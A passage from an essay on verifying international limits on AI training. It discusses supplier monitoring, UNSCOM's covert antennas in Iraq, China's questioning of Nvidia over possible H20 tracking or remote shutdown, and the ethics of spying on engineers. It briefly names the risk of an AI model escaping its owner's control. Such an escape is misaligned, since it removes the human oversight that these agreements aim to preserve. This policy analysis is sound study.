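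Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, thinks AI would make such a disagreement harder to settle. Software that can spot a forbidden training run in monitoring data can also infer things the monitored state never agreed to reveal, such as how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly the country could mobilise its chips. The state also has to consider what future software might find in data stored today, so it hands over less. This leaves more doubt about compliance and the other side asks for more access, which is why Daley's argument implies that better monitoring technology can make agreement less likely.

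Supplier records would be particularly vulnerable, because an analyst could combine a harmless-looking series of monthly transformer deliveries with satellite images, job advertisements and electricity data to work out where a country planned to expand its industry. Daley draws on *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), which studies how the overlap between civilian and military uses affects arms control. A missile silo is easy to recognise and separate from civilian life, whereas a fermenter may make beer, vaccines or germ weapons. A transformer is more like the fermenter, because it looks the same whoever buys it and the whole economy depends on it. Monitoring electrical suppliers would therefore expose a lot of ordinary industry while producing rather weak evidence.

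Opponents of an agreement can also exploit the remaining doubt. During the test-ban debates, they pointed out that a state could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, although this would have been difficult and might have left other signs. An opponent of an AI limit could similarly argue that a state might hide a data centre under a dam, or build fifty small ones, and demand access that the other side would never grant.

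Daley doesn't try to measure how strong this cycle is, and it has worked in reverse at least once. In the talks that led to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept them itself. Coe and Vaynman describe the narrower scheme that replaced this proposal. It allowed access to one production plant and used a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing its design. Both sides accepted that they might miss some cheating.

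Daley wants AI monitoring channels to have "filterability", meaning that the inspected state should be able to check what a channel collected, what the monitor kept and whom the monitor told. A treaty agency that received factory reports could try to meet that standard, but a government that had secretly copied the same order book could not. Daley also says his whole argument holds only if both states want some warning of what the other is doing. A leader who expected a permanent advantage from AI would have little reason to join a monitoring arrangement.

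### The antennas in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to verify that Iraq gave up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. UNSCOM eventually monitored more than 300 sites, many of them with cameras. At first, inspectors had to drive to the sites to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through relay stations.

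The American technicians who installed the system were intelligence operatives who hid antennas in the relay stations to pick up Iraqi army communications, according to *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.*, a Washington Post investigation (Gellman, 1999). The messages had little to do with banned weapons, and the United States didn't tell UNSCOM's leaders. Officials said they had considered the risk of discrediting arms inspections but thought they were unlikely to be caught. However, an Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed encrypted transmissions, suspected American eavesdropping and told Tehran. Britain intercepted the report and asked the National Security Agency for an explanation in May 1997, but didn't get one.

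A separate operation, approved by UNSCOM, listened to the Iraqi security services' radios to learn how they were hiding weapons. But the same services also protected Saddam. Press reports in January 1999 claimed that the information had helped the United States choose targets for its air strikes the month before, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. A US official said that no intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM had been used to try to overthrow the regime, CBS News reported.

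Rolf Ekeus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, doubted the story about the antennas because Iraqi technicians regularly took the relay stations apart and should have found them. His successor, Richard Butler, reportedly told associates that if the story was true, both men had been "played for suckers".

Iraq had stopped inspections in August 1998 and other monitoring in October, and UNSCOM withdrew its staff just before the air strikes in December, so the press reports were not to blame for the end of inspections. But they did show that Iraq had been at least partly right in its long-standing accusation that the inspectors were spying. A UN panel then recommended employing inspectors directly wherever possible instead of borrowing them from governments (Springer, *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*). The Security Council created a replacement for UNSCOM in December 1999,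 but six months later there were still no inspectors in Iraq, according to *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament* (2000) by Ritter, a former UNSCOM inspector. Inspectors didn't return until November 2002.

The monitor therefore lost almost four years of access. Coe and Vaynman note that American agencies came to base their belief in a continuing weapons programme almost entirely on presumption. Iraq had most often obstructed visits to Saddam's palaces and the offices that handled his security, where an inspection could help somebody overthrow him. Many officials in Washington took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

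*Sanctions with Inspectors* puts less weight on the spying and argues that Saddam stopped cooperating mainly because he came to believe that sanctions would remain whatever he revealed. In a recording from August 1991, he complained that he had given up his weapons and received "not even a piece of bread" in return. The two explanations are compatible, but the second also points to a risk for an AI agreement, because China would have little reason to open its suppliers' records to inspection if every American export control stayed in place even when inspectors found no violations.

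### Nvidia and the Chinese regulator

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, the weaker chip made for the Chinese market. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator wanted to know whether anyone could track the chips or turn them off remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had a backdoor (CTV News, *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*). The US government had let H20 sales to China resume about two weeks earlier.

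In a statement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator supported its suspicion by citing US lawmakers' calls for "tracking and location" features, and claimed that American experts considered the technology ready. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress that May but not yet law, would require location tracking in export-controlled chips. Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip* noted that the dispute cast doubt on the American hope of keeping China "addicted" to US technology.

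In the following weeks, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20. It is unclear how much of this was due to fear of tracking, because Beijing also wanted customers for its own chip makers. Nvidia's sales records don't cover data centres that switch to Huawei, so a monitor relying on those records would miss them. Proposing a tracking feature gave Beijing a reason to speed up that switch before the feature had located any chips.

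A limited design might have caused less alarm. Scher and Thiergart note that a location check could reveal only a chip's approximate location. But the Chinese regulator would still have to believe that the same hardware couldn't shut the chip down. That August, Reuters reported that American officials had hidden trackers in server shipments, which probably made this harder to believe.

### Ways to lower the cost

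Panda and McKeon argue that good verification depends on avoiding worst-case thinking, though they recognise that governments find this harder as the stakes rise. Fear of a Soviet first strike, for example, never really left American planning. Their advice would help with the nine transformers, since a monitor who assumes the worst about every smelter will never finish investigating. But it leaves open which bad cases a government can safely ignore, and some people want an AI agreement precisely because of the worst case. Governments could at least narrow the question by agreeing in advance how large a hidden project must be to matter.

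Reciprocal access makes inspections easier to accept at home. *If you can't trust then verify* describes how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory while Russians checked what left a plant in Utah. The missile plants were roughly comparable, but if the United States and China had equal rights to inspect each other's suppliers, the United States would learn far more, because much of what China would learn from American suppliers is already available in permits, company accounts and local newspapers. South Korea, whose factory would supply much of the information in the transformer example, would get access in return only if the treaty granted it.

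Managed access works best when inspectors can check a single physical feature, as with the missile sensor. Access to delivery addresses is harder to limit, because the monitor needs the same information that the owner wants to keep secret. Software that reported only mismatches with declared sites would help, and Lawfare describes cryptographic methods for proving to the other side that the agreed program ran on the data, without revealing the data. But the program would not detect transformers that the factory had left out of its order book.

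Neutral inspectors would in principle solve the problem, because they could learn everything and tell each side only whether the other had complied. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* proposes Australia as a provider of AI verification, but Beijing is unlikely to consider Australia neutral, because it is allied with the United States and shares intelligence with it. Coe and Vaynman add that both sides must trust a third party to report cheating and to keep spies out of its staff, and they cite UNSCOM as an example of how that can fail. Hiring inspectors directly, as the UN panel recommended, would help somewhat. But most people who understand large AI facilities work for American or Chinese companies, so an international agency would probably have to recruit from the two countries it was monitoring.

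### When spying on a supplier is justified

The philosopher Cécile Fabre, in *Spying Through a Glass Darkly* (2022), argues that a state's spying is morally justified only when it is a necessary and proportionate means of preventing violations of people's fundamental rights. When those conditions hold, she thinks the state can even have a moral duty to spy.

Supplier monitoring may be unjustified, because training a large model in secret doesn't in itself violate anyone's rights. It might create a serious risk of violating them if the model could help its owner attack another country or could escape its owner's control. Someone who takes those dangers seriously can justify spying to prevent them, but someone who thinks the agreement mainly protects an American commercial lead can't, at least on Fabre's account. The purpose also has to stay the same. An agency would lose its justification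 if it read a Korean factory's order book to look for hidden data centres, then passed the factory's prices to an American competitor.

Spying on a supplier is necessary only if no less harmful method would work. The United States could ask South Korea to obtain the order for the nine transformers, so it shouldn't start by hacking the factory. The case for hacking is stronger if the manufacturer is Chinese, state-controlled and would probably falsify its reports. But spying also isn't necessary if it can't find the project. If the developers have split their chips among small sites, no large transformer order exists, and reading the factory's files harms people without revealing the project. The justification for watching electrical suppliers would therefore weaken as algorithms improved and hidden projects needed less power.

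Whether a search is proportionate depends partly on how many innocent people it affects. In the earlier example with five channels, the monitor would investigate about 110 lawful sites for every project it found. If investigating a site means reading a delivery record, that seems a minor intrusion compared with the benefit of exposing a dangerous project. If it means publicly accusing a company or bribing one of its employees, the monitor would inflict that harm about 110 times for every project it found.

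Most of the people who would lose confidentiality have nothing to do with a hidden project. A manager who knowingly helps to conceal one has a weak claim to confidentiality, but a salesman deceived by a front company still has a strong one, as do the supplier's other customers.

### Employees and engineers

The people an intelligence service recruits face the greatest danger. An officer with diplomatic protection can usually go home if an operation fails, but a clerk at a Chinese transformer factory faces prison, and Chinese law allows the death penalty for the most serious espionage. Such operations are also getting harder to hide. Harding notes in *Intelligence in a Transparent World* that in 2010 Emirati investigators used camera footage, travel records and phone records to identify, in less than a month, the Israeli team that had killed a Hamas official in Dubai. Mulligan suggests that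 counter-intelligence services could adapt crime-prediction software to predict where foreign officers will meet their sources.

An employee who understands these risks can at least refuse them. It is harder to justify using someone who doesn't, such as a cooling engineer who tells a friendly consultant how many units she installed without knowing who employs him. Her own government may treat even this tiny contribution as spying. Keeping her uninformed would mostly benefit the agency, which would be imposing a risk she never accepted. The agency would also have no easy way to rescue her without revealing what she had done.

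Tracking engineers for their skills would affect many more people than those working on a hidden project. Suppose a country has 20,000 specialists in high-voltage power and liquid cooling, and a hidden project needs 300 of them. If 5% drop out of public view each year for ordinary reasons, such as illness, a new baby or a job in another industry, then about 1,000 innocent people will look much like the 300. To tell them apart, the monitor would have to examine their travel, phones and families.

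A list of those engineers would also be dangerous if someone else obtained it. *Sanctions with Inspectors* describes how Israel covertly targeted Iraqi scientists for murder and sabotaged their equipment. A government that compiles such a list for verification can't guarantee how a later government will use it. Counting how many commissioning teams each contractor has booked, without recording names, would expose far less and might still reveal an unexplained shortage, but it would be less useful for finding the site.

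### Suspicion by nationality

Spying on suppliers would prompt governments to look for spies among their own engineers, and the United States recently did this badly. In November 2018, the Justice Department began its China Initiative to combat economic espionage, but many of the cases were against academics accused of not disclosing Chinese funding or affiliations. In December 2021, MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases and nearly 150 defendants. Almost 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted, though many cases were still open.

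Some of the best-known prosecutions under the US Justice Department's China Initiative failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021, and prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, in January 2022. The department ended the programme the next month. Matthew Olsen, who announced the decision, said he hadn't found that prejudice drove the prosecutions but that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias.

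The damage went beyond the defendants. Xie and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, and 61% said they had thought about leaving the country. People who felt threatened may have been more likely to respond, so the true share could be lower. A monitor should still worry about this result, because treating engineers with ties to both countries as suspects gives them a good reason to say nothing. They are among the people most likely to hear of a hidden project in China and to be able to explain it to Americans.

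In a more recent case, press reports in late 2026 alleged that a suspected Chinese operative had targeted Nvidia's chief executive. CSET's *Espionage, AI, and the Risks of Strategic Overreaction* points out that the reports didn't prove that anyone had transferred technology or that the chief executive had acted improperly. China denied the allegations, and Nvidia's board said it had no reason to think company secrets were compromised. A Chinese-born technician at a cooling firm, without a board and lawyers to defend her, may lose her clearance and her job over a similar allegation before anyone establishes the facts.

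### Firms between two governments

Nvidia had trouble with both the American and Chinese governments over the H20 within four months. A smaller supplier would find this much harder to survive. If the Korean transformer maker reported the metals company's order, it might lose its Chinese customers or face an investigation in China. If it refused to report the order, the United States could restrict its American business.

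A supplier that an intelligence agency has secretly hacked is in an even worse position, because it may lose its customers' trust over something it neither chose nor knew about. Governments could reduce the unfairness by making every covered supplier report, so that no firm stood out for cooperating, and by compensating firms for losses from the monitoring. Compensating a secretly hacked firm is nearly impossible, though, because the payment would reveal the operation.

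### Missed projects and false accusations

The diplomatic and ethical objections to spying have to be weighed against the harm that a hidden project could do. If the project produced a decisive military advantage or an AI system that nobody could control, it would harm people who had never heard of the agreement, so deciding not to spy could also harm people.

But large stakes don't justify every accusation. Suppose missing a real project would be 50 times as bad as accusing an innocent state. Treating each lead separately, an accusation then makes sense only if the chance that the lead is real is above

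$$\frac{1}{1+50} \approx 2\%.$$

In the earlier example, fewer than one lead in a hundred was real, so a raw lead would justify further checks but not an accusation. Someone who thought a missed project was 1,000 times as bad as a false accusation would set the threshold for accusing at 0.1%, and would accuse all 20 innocent sites on the monitor's list. But 20 false accusations could end the agreement, and both states would then be free to build the projects it was meant to prevent.

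A false accusation can also get people killed. The American government cited Iraq's aluminium tubes when arguing for war, and a government convinced that a smelter contained a dangerous AI might bomb it. An attack should therefore require much stronger evidence than a question or an inspection.

The best ethical argument for spying may be that it can sometimes prevent such a mistake. If a stolen order book showed that the metals company had also bought rectifiers, the United States would have good reason to believe the smelter extension was real and drop the matter. This works only if the agency looks as hard for innocent explanations as for evidence of guilt, and if its findings reach the people who need them. In the dispute over the tubes, the rocket measurements did not reach those people.
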